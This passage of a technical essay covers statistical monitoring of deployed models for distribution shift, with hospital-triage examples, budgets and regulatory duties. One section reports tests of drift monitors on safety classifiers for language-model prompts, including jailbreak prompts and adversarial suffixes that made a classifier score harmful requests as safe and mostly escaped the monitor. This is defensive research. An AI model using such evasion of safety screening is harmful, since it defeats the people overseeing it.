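If one forecast covers steps 1 to 96 and the next covers steps 2 to 97, they share 95 labels, the true values for those steps. When the forecasts are as good as possible, each new score drops one squared error from the sum and adds another, so a single unusual value raises 96 scores in a row.

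The scores are not exchangeable, even though they all have the same distribution. Exchangeability would require scores 1 and 2 to be related in the same way as scores 1 and 97, but scores 1 and 2 are almost equal, while scores 1 and 97 share no labels and are independent. With independent errors, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96, falling to zero at 96 steps. A stretch of high scores therefore produces a stretch of small p-values, which makes the martingale grow.

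The simulations compared two ways of generating labels, in 60 runs of 20,000 steps each, with a scorer given the true process. In one, each forecast got fresh noise. In the other, all labels came from a single noise series, so they overlapped as real ones do. Each label on its own had the same distribution either way. With fresh noise, the textbook martingale reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on the random numbers that broke ties, which fits the 5% limit. With overlapping labels, it reached 20 in 58 or 59 runs.

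Keeping only every 96th score removes the overlap. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the 5% limit in the simulation, as long as the scorer does not learn from the data. On the real records, the martingale reached 20 in 3% to 4% of the thinned sequences, compared with 63% to 67% of equally long blocks of consecutive scores. The share was higher for the weather record, at 13% to 19% after thinning. Many of these sequences come from the same run, so the percentages describe these records and do not estimate a false-alarm rate.

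Thinning also discards 95 of every 96 scores, which reduces the test's power. A live version of the thinned monitor alarmed in 10 or 11 of 45 clean runs instead of all 45, but mostly because it had fewer chances to alarm. Its alarm rate per score was only 42% lower with immediate labels and 17% lower with delayed ones.

Errors were also dependent for reasons other than overlap. One-step-ahead errors share no labels, yet when Han and colleagues scaled the frozen models' one-step-ahead errors by their typical size in training, the martingale reached 20 in all 45 runs. When they based the scale on the latest 250 errors instead, it reached 20 in 12 of 45. Conditions that persist for a while make neighbouring errors similar, and thinning by the length of the forecast does not remove that similarity.

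The adapter's own learning can also look like a shift. In another simulation without drift, the adapter's estimate of the noise had not yet settled when monitoring began, so the scores rose slowly and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. There were no alarms when monitoring began after 2,000 steps instead of 500.

### A lasting change that only the frozen model showed

Constant alarms did not make the monitor sensitive to real changes. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, the adapter adjusted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level up to step 2,000. A different detector, which guarantees only a long average time before a false alarm, alarmed on the frozen model's errors within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. It did not alarm on the adapter's errors in any run.

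The frozen model's alarms were also fairly specific. The detector raised no alarms during those 960 steps in any of the 45 matching runs without the change. When run to the end of the record, a thinned version of the detector raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs with the change and in 8 of 45 without it. Its formal guarantee still does not hold, because the errors are dependent.

An alarm may be unnecessary if the adapter has learned the new conditions. But if a faulty sensor caused the change, the adapter has learned to forecast the faulty readings, and its small errors hide the fault.

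Han and colleagues compared the adapter with the frozen model under two realistic arrangements, in which the adapter either waited for all 96 true values or used each value as it arrived. They tested 15 combinations of model and record under each arrangement, and the adapter did worse in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Its squared error was typically 60% higher than the frozen model's when it waited and 34% higher when it used each value as it arrived.

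With immediate labels, the same adapter won 12 of 15 comparisons and cut the error by 15% to 83%. However, 95 of the 96 values it had just learned from were also among the values it had to forecast next, so it had in effect been trained on the answers. An evaluation that ignores the label delay can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether an adaptive system helps.

Another published adapter, ORCA, beat the frozen models on all 12 combinations outside the weather record, so the losses may be specific to this design. But the martingale also reached 20 on ORCA's errors in all 45 runs, so even a useful adapter can produce scores that a standard monitor cannot handle.

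### Responses that made the forecasts worse

After an alarm, the adapter multiplied the uncertainty of its current estimates by four, allowed them to change faster for 50 steps, and fixed the rate at which it forgot old data. Higher uncertainty gives the next observations more influence, which helps if they reflect new conditions and hurts if they are errors.

The table shows how many of 450 runs diverged, meaning their error exceeded 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast. Some runs used clean data, and others used several kinds of corrupted labels.

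| Response to an alarm | Diverged, immediate labels | Diverged, delayed labels |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor and no response | 0 | 1 |
| Full response | 60 | 2 |
| Uncertainty reset only | 60 | 2 |
| Full response without the reset | 1 | 3 |

Much of the damage came from a three-step disturbance in the weather record. When labels arrived immediately, the full response turned this disturbance into a divergence for two of the three frozen models in every repeat, as did the reset alone.

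Delayed labels prevented most divergences, but the full response still increased the error. Han and colleagues ran each frozen model on the clean weather record with 20 random seeds, and the full response gave a higher error than no response in all 60 runs. The average squared error rose from 0.29 to 0.52 for the first model, from 5.75 to 8.74 for the second and from 0.52 to 1.63 for the third. Without the reset, the averages were 0.32, 2.33 and 0.32, so the rest of the response slightly hurt the first model and helped the other two.

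A simpler safeguard, which used no martingale, limited or skipped any update whose error was too large. This rule should affect 0.1% of steps on a well-specified adapter, but it typically affected 34% of clean steps. It worked well against isolated corrupted labels. But when labels froze at one value for a while, error on the four non-weather records rose to between 2.7 and 14.8 times its clean level, compared with 0.9 to 2.8 times for an adapter without the safeguard.

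Han and colleagues' first design raised the error by up to 863%. Their second limited such increases better by mixing the adapter's forecast with the frozen model's, giving more weight to whichever had the smaller past errors. On clean data with delayed labels, the mixture's error was typically within 0.3% of the frozen model's and at worst 17.7% above it. Corrupted labels can still distort the weights, because both forecasts' errors are measured against the labels received.

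### Fast alarms on a change in the mix of classes

A system can avoid this feedback by correcting its calibration after an alarm and leaving its model unchanged. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested the parts of such a system on four classifiers that screen messages to language models for harmful content.

The monitor needs no labels. It compares the distribution of the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with that of the first 100 or 200, and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. Leong set the threshold using 50 streams without a shift. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, mixed-language text or real attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Five kinds of shift, four classifiers,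 two window lengths and 20 repeats gave 800 tests.

In 694 of the 800 tests, or 86.8%, the monitor alarmed after the shift and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. With the shorter window, these alarms came after an average of 39.7 new prompts. The monitor missed no shifts, but it failed the other 106 tests because it alarmed too early, on the stream without a shift, or both. The false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% depending on the classifier, and may be too low because the control prompts also appeared in the data used to set the threshold.

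The streams made detection easier by changing from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a classifier that was working perfectly would have given higher scores after the change and set off the alarm. Leong acknowledges that the tests measure how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Leong also did 40 runs in which one of the classifiers did fail, using 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had fooled it into scoring them as safe. Its monitor missed the change in 38 of these runs, although so few prompts would be hard to detect in any case.

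A partial change is harder to detect than a complete one. In simulations where part of the traffic was new, the monitor reached 80% power only when at least a fifth of the prompts were new. A method that accumulates small deviations over time reached that power when 4% were new, after about 930 prompts. Leong also tried a set of overlapping betting tests, which raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams. But when a fifth of the prompts had changed, these tests detected 13% of the shifts for one classifier, Llama Guard, while the original monitor detected 97%.

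When Leong replaced one classifier's uniform test traffic with a varied mixture of ordinary, harmless traffic, including conversations, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold using representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

### A reweighting step that failed silently

After an alarm, Leong's system reweights the old calibration cases. As in WATCH, the weights come from a second classifier trained to tell old texts from new ones, and Leong's system keeps every weight between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated the texts perfectly, so every calibration case looked entirely unlike the new data and got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the calibration barely changed.

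The table shows the coverage of 90% prediction sets after a shift to paraphrased harmful prompts. The last column shows how many equally weighted cases the 300 reweighted cases are equivalent to.

| Safety classifier | Before the shift | After, no reweighting | After, reweighted | Equivalent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
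| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

A high equivalent number normally means that reweighting has reduced precision only slightly. Here, 300 out of 300 means that the reweighting changed nothing, so a hospital that checked only for low numbers would have approved the three failures.

The second classifier works with 768 to 4,096 numbers for each text but only a few hundred texts, so it can find a difference between almost any two groups. Leong split one classifier's old texts into two groups at random, with no shift between them. The second classifier still told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the texts it had trained on, but it did hardly better than chance on texts it had not seen.

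Reducing each text to the 32 combinations of numbers that vary most kept the weights from collapsing for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. After a shift to real jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 combinations, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong measured the recovery in coverage only for this kind of shift.

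These gains are weaker evidence than they look. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so reweighting had no harmful calibration cases to give more weight to. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets, so some of the regained coverage may have come from sets that contain both answers and therefore always include the correct one.

Leong also tested the monitor and the reweighting separately. The coverage tests used 200 examples from after the shift, but the alarm came after about 40 on average, when a live system would have had much less data for estimating weights. The trials therefore do not show that the full sequence of alarm and reweighting restores coverage.

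### Warnings before coverage falls

A monitor that needs no labels might give a warning before coverage falls. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested this on models that classify networks. Their monitor uses a second model, trained to explain the classifier's predictions, to track which connections in a network the classifier relies on. They compared when the monitor raised alarms with when the coverage of 90% prediction sets collapsed.

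The idea depends on the model having a fallback. Suppose a triage model can recognise an urgent case from either the vital signs or the nurse's notes. If the notes slowly become less informative, the model relies more on the vital signs, and its explanations change while its predictions are still good. Coverage falls only once the vital signs become less informative too.

In simulations with 30 runs for each kind of change, alarms came a median of 8 to 14.5 steps before coverage collapsed under four kinds of gradual change. Each step was a batch of 64 networks. When both patterns that the model could use disappeared at once, no warning came before the collapse. As expected, warning time depended on whether the model could fall back on the second pattern. Under one gradual change, the median warning was 29 steps for the 18 models that still worked well without the first pattern.

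When the background connections became denser, coverage collapsed in all 30 runs, but the monitor's main signal never raised an alarm. A second signal, which tracks how the model's reliance is distributed over different kinds of connections, raised an alarm in 29 of those runs. Szandala and Raczkowski added this signal after seeing the main one fail in another test. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten held-out runs with a harmless change. A simpler monitor of the number of connections per node gave comparable warnings and also detected the denser background, so an early alarm did not require the explanations.

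On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial drift, the main signal warned a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell and gave no false alarms in 15 control runs. Coverage was useless as a measure of harm because the prediction sets for illicit transactions had become so wide that they almost never excluded the true answer. When a real darknet market shut down, the monitor gave no warning in any of 15 runs.

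### Checks on the whole system

Before launch, the hospital can extend the shuffled replay that measures its monitor's power to the complete system, including the real responses to alarms. Eight or more alarms in 60 shuffled replays without an added shift would suggest a fault in the monitor, because with a 5% false-alarm limit the chance of that many is only about 1%. The hospital should also replay a quiet year of records in their original order. If this replay sets off an alarm but the shuffled ones don't, the cases may depend on one another, or the year may not have been as quiet as it seemed. The records should include every kind of patient the department usually sees, since a threshold set on a narrow sample leads to alarms over ordinary variation.

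Each label should reach the monitor only once. If the hospital gave the monitor the past seven days' miss rate each day, consecutive values would share 120 of their 140 labelled cases, and one bad day would affect seven values in a row. Using one value a week would remove the overlap but leave only 52 values a year. Scoring each patient separately avoids the overlap and keeps all 7,300 labels. Patients who return several times in a week can still produce similar scores, so the hospital could keep only one visit from each.

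If the hospital lets its model or threshold adapt, it should keep a frozen copy running in the background on the same patients. Suppose it replaces the fixed threshold of 0.82 with adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the sets after misses. If a shift doubles the miss rate at the old threshold to 20%, the adaptive sets grow until about 10% miss again, and a monitor that counts their misses has no lasting increase to detect. The nurses would notice only that the sets contain more urgency levels. A monitor of the old threshold would still record a 20% miss rate. Comparing the two miss rates shows whether the adaptive sets have compensated for the shift, and their average size shows how much they had to grow to do so.

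The hospital should test its response to an alarm separately, including on data where nothing has shifted. It can force an alarm on random dates in the shuffled replay, carry out the planned recalibration and compare the misses with those of the old threshold. It should then repeat the test with an added shift, using only the inputs and labels that would have arrived by that date. If the response uses reweighting, the hospital should also check that the weights differ between cases and that the underlying classifier can distinguish old patients from new ones it has not seen before.

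## Writing the rule for a high-stakes deployment

The hospital should write its rule down before launch. If someone changes the bet or the budget after seeing how the wealth has moved, the limit on false alarms no longer holds. A rule for the triage model could look like this.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage claim | Each quarter, the hospital states an upper limit on the average miss rate among patients seen up to 14 days earlier. All four limits hold together with probability at least 95%. It claims nothing about single patients or groups. |
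| Harmful shift | A rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% |
| Monitored quantity | Misses at the fixed threshold of 0.82, tested against a rate of 10% |
| Labels | A computer draws 20 of each day's 200 patients at random. Clinicians label all of them within 14 days, and a second clinician settles cases that the first cannot. |
| False-alarm budget | 5% a year, with 2.5% for the first monitor, 1.25% for the second and so on |
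| Expiry | Nurses stop using the sets once the newest labelled patient was seen more than 35 days ago, or when anyone changes the model or the records software. |
| Fallback | Ordinary triage without the sets, while the model keeps producing them in the background |
| Reopening | The patient safety officer, who does not work on the model, reopens the gate once fresh labels rule out a miss rate of 15%. |

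Because the monitor tests misses directly, an alarm is false only if the true miss rate has never exceeded 10%. But if an unlucky calibration set has caused a 12% miss rate since launch, the hospital can't rely on the monitor to raise an alarm. The monitor's bet is tuned to a 15% miss rate, so the evidence it accumulates tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 12.4%.

The 35 days come from the earlier guess that abrupt harmful changes happen about once every two years, which makes the chance of one in any 35 days just under 5%. Labels are 14 days old when they arrive, so the gate would stay open for three more weeks if reviews stopped.

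### Setting the false-alarm budget from costs

A smaller δ means fewer needless shutdowns but slower detection, because the evidence needed for an alarm grows with ln(1/δ). The part of the year's expected cost that depends on δ is roughly

(1 − π)δC + πc ln(1/δ)/(r × KL).

Here π is the probability of a harmful shift during the year, C the cost of a needless shutdown, c the cost of each day a shift goes undetected, and r the number of labels a day. KL is the average evidence per label, 0.0122 for a rise to 15%.

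The hospital can measure both kinds of harm in misses. An undetected rise to 15% causes ten extra misses a day, so c is 10. Suppose a day of triage without the sets does as much harm as eight misses. A shutdown lasts about 15 days if the hospital recalibrates with a cautious threshold, so C is 120. The table uses π = 0.2.

| δ | Days of labels due to ln(1/δ) | Cost of needless shutdowns | Cost of slower detection | Total |
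|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.6 | 19.2 | 13.2 | 32.4 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 9.6 | 18.8 | 28.4 |
| 5% | 12.2 | 4.8 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| 1% | 18.8 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| 0.1% | 28.2 | 0.1 | 56.5 | 56.6 |

The total is lowest at

δ = πc/[(1 − π)C × r × KL],

which is 8.5% here. The curve is flat around that point, and a budget of 5% costs only about one more expected miss a year. The hospital might prefer it anyway, since nurses who have seen few false alarms are more likely to act on the next one.

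Very strict budgets are harder to justify. Tightening the budget from 5% to 1% delays detection of a rise to 15% by almost a week and adds about 66 misses each time such a shift occurs. A budget below 1% makes sense if a shutdown is about ten times as costly as assumed here, or if harmful shifts happen only about once in fifty years.

### Budgets over repeated restarts

The monitor restarts after each recalibration and at the start of each year. If the false-alarm probability in every run reaches its 5% limit, a false alarm is certain eventually. Over ten independent runs without a shift, the probability of at least one is 40%.

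The hospital can keep the total below δ by giving the first run δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on. The alarm threshold then doubles with each restart, from 40 to 80 to 160. Each doubling delays detection by 2.8 days for a rise to 15% and by about 16 days for a rise to 12%. Budgets of δ/(k(k + 1)) for run k also add up to δ but shrink more slowly in the long run.

| Run | Total false-alarm probability, 5% for every run | Extra delay with halving budgets | Extra delay with δ/(k(k + 1)) |
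|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.8 days | 2.8 days |
| 2 | 10% | 5.7 days | 7.3 days |
| 5 | 23% | 14 days | 14 days |
| 10 | 40% | 28 days | 19 days |

The extra delays are for a rise to 15%, compared with a run that has the full 5%.

The third choice is to guarantee only the average time between false alarms, a guarantee that stays the same however often the monitor restarts. In the version of WATCH that does this, the guaranteed average is 20,000 cases, or 2.7 years of the hospital's labels. If false alarms came at a constant rate with that average, each year would have a 31% chance of at least one. Reducing that chance to a 5% annual budget would require an average of about 142,000 cases between false alarms.

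The hospital's rule combines the first two choices. Within each year, each budget is half the previous one, so the year's total stays below 5%. The budgets then reset for the next year. The hospital accepts that it will probably have a false alarm at some point in the next few decades so that detection doesn't keep getting slower.

### An invented year

The year starts after an initial round of reviews has ruled out a 15% miss rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume misses occur at exactly their average rate, so the 20 daily labels include two misses before the shift and three after it.

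The monitor is a restarting betting test that splits its initial wealth of 1 into 365 equal shares, one for each day. Each day it adds one share to the wealth in play, then multiplies the total by 1.5 for each miss and by 0.944 for each covered case. It raises an alarm when the wealth in play reaches 40.

Nothing changes from day 1 to day 91, and the wealth in play settles at about 0.011. By day 91 the hospital has labels for patients seen up to day 77, with 154 misses among 1,540 cases. An ordinary binomial bound, using a quarter of the 5% error allowance, puts their average miss rate at no more than 11.8%.

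On day 92 a nearby clinic closes, its patients come to the emergency department, and the miss rate rises to 15%. The first labels from after the change arrive on day 106, by which time about 140 extra misses have happened. On day 120 the wealth is still only 0.9. On day 136 it reaches 47 and the monitor raises an alarm. By then it has processed 620 labels from after the shift, 93 of them misses.

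The monitor takes 45 days to detect the shift, and by then there have been 450 extra misses. A bettor who knew the date of the shift and could use the whole 5% budget would have needed about 26 days. The monitor takes longer because it spreads its wealth over the year and keeps half of its budget for later runs. With real, irregular counts, the delay would have a standard deviation of about 17 days.

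**From day 137 to day 151**, nurses triage 3,000 patients without the sets. By day 146, the hospital has 200 labels from patients seen after the last case that the monitor used. It sets the new threshold at the 188th smallest of their scores, for an expected miss rate of about 6.5%. The next 100 labels include six misses at this threshold. On these cases, a bet against a miss rate of 15% turns a wealth of 1 into more than 50. The rule requires 20, so the safety officer reopens the gate.

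**Days 152 to 365.** The miss rate stays at 6.5%. The second monitor has a budget of 1.25% and an alarm threshold of 80.

| Day | The hospital can write | It should not write |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Up to day 77, the average miss rate was at most 11.8%. A rise to 15% that began after about day 46 may not have raised an alarm yet. | There has been no alarm, so coverage is still 90%. |
| 120 | There has been no alarm. The newest labels are from day 106. | The system has been stable for four months. |
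| 136 | The monitor has raised an alarm, and nurses will stop using the sets. We do not yet know when the miss rate rose or by how much. | We are 97.5% sure that the miss rate has risen. |
| 151 | We have a new threshold. Labels that we did not use to set it rule out a 15% miss rate, with a 5% chance of error. | Coverage is back to 90%. |
| 365 | The miss rate was about 15% for six weeks, before the alarm. | The miss rate for the year was 8.5%, so we met our target. |

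The probability that the alarm on day 136 is false can be higher than the 2.5% false-alarm budget, so the two should not be confused. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, monitors with a power of 0.95 and this budget would raise 190 correct alarms and up to 20 false ones, so about one alarm in ten could be false.

The 8.5% on day 365 is accurate, since the sets missed about 5,950 of the 70,000 patients for whom nurses used them. But the low miss rate after recalibration hides the rise in the miss rate among the 9,000 patients seen between the shift and the alarm. To estimate that rise, the hospital should use the 280 labels that were outstanding on the day of the alarm. They include 42 misses at the old threshold, for an estimated miss rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 20%.

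### Official duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A hospital that develops its own triage model and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, it must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime so it can evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

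In December 2026, the monitoring duty in Article 72 of the EU AI Act has little practical content, because it is a duty to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the classification rules and requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general application date unchanged at 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the monitoring duty as already in force for some Annex I products.

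A model already in use when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 72 sets no minimum power, no maximum delay and no required response to an alarm. The Act comes closest to requiring action in its definition of monitoring, whose purpose is to identify "any need to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One could argue that a monitor with no power to detect harmful shifts fails this purpose, but the Act leaves the provider to decide how much power is enough. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Providers will need a plan, but according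 to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), using the template will be voluntary.

If the model counts as a medical device, post-market surveillance is a core ongoing obligation under EU law, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. Official guidance from December 2025, summarised in IPN's *MDCG 2025-10*, calls for a plan with defined methods, running from data collection and analysis to conclusions and corrective action. The hospital's rule would fit into such a plan.

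The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices get changes approved in advance and then make them without a new submission each time. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The plan for the triage model could include recalibration after an alarm.

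The earlier edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), lists questions that a plan should answer, such as what triggers retraining (observed drift is one example), what the acceptance criteria are, how the manufacturer will choose the sample size, how it will respond to unexpected drops in performance, and whether it can return to an earlier version. The test data must stay separate from the development data, much as the hospital checks its new threshold on fresh cases.

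That edition does prescribe a response when a change fails its performance tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem. The manufacturer must record the failure and not make the change. The edition prescribes no equivalent response to a drift alarm on a device already in use, and it sets no minimum power for detecting drift. Its example about patient-monitoring software gives the baseline sensitivity and the allowed loss as y% and z%, for the manufacturer to replace with specific values. The guidance is not binding.

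### What current software provides

MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* shows that the monitoring takes little code. The user passes in a calibrated model and labelled cases, and the software computes the p-values, places the bets and tracks the wealth. It can issue a warning when the wealth reaches the alarm threshold, but the user decides what happens next.

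The software offers two ways of betting, the Simple Jumper and a plug-in method that estimates from past p-values which values are becoming more common. The demonstration uses 480 calibration cases followed by 1,200 test cases, with a shift halfway through the test cases. The table gives the number of cases between the shift and the alarm.

| Stream | Simple Jumper | Plug-in method |
|---|---|---|
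| Subtle shift | 192 | 409 |
| Abrupt shift | 66 | 173 |
| No shift | no alarm, final wealth 0.00013 | no alarm, final wealth 0.30 |

The Simple Jumper was faster both times in this demonstration, although the accompanying text states that the plug-in method often reacts faster to strong shifts. Each result comes from a single run, so the table does not measure power. The last row also shows that a quiet period can make a later alarm harder to raise. After 1,680 cases without a shift, the Simple Jumper would have to multiply its wealth by about 150,000 to raise an alarm, and the plug-in method by only 67.

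MAPIE's separate risk-monitoring tool suits the hospital's rule better. It is based on the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks harm instead of distribution shifts and can work with labels that arrive late and cover only some cases. The δ setting needs checking because the documentation calls δ the confidence level and gives the false-alert probability as 1 − δ, the opposite of the convention used here.

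The hospital still has to decide which shift would be harmful, draw patients at random, measure power on its own cases, divide the budget between restarts, and set the expiry date and the fallback.

When a model forecasts a full probability distribution for a number, such as a patient's waiting time, another option is PITMonitor, which Tristan Farran presented in *When Your Model Stops Working* in March 2026. It uses the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If a patient waits 70 minutes and the model had given a 90% chance of 70 minutes or less, this value is 0.9. For a calibrated model, these values are uniform between 0 and 1, and a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile misses when the value falls outside 0.05 to 0.95. PITMonitor can therefore detect changes in coverage at every level, not just at 90%.

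It ranks each value among all earlier ones and bets on the ranks that have been common recently. Like the monitor in the invented year, it reserves some wealth for every possible start date, but its shares shrink over time so that it can run indefinitely.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a shift and 2,500 after. With the false-alarm limit set at 5%, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the shift in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that spread through the data in stages. At 20 labels a day, detecting the staged change would take 96 days, plus the two-week wait. ADWIN, an established drift detector, took 27, 27 and 115 cases and raised fewer false alarms, but it does not cap the probability of a false alarm over an unlimited run.

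PITMonitor checks only whether calibration has changed. It can raise an alarm when a model improves, and it is designed to stay silent about a model whose calibration has been equally poor since launch. Farran also warns that it may miss a shift after a long quiet period. A hospital using it would still need to check the miss rate separately before letting nurses rely on the forecasts.
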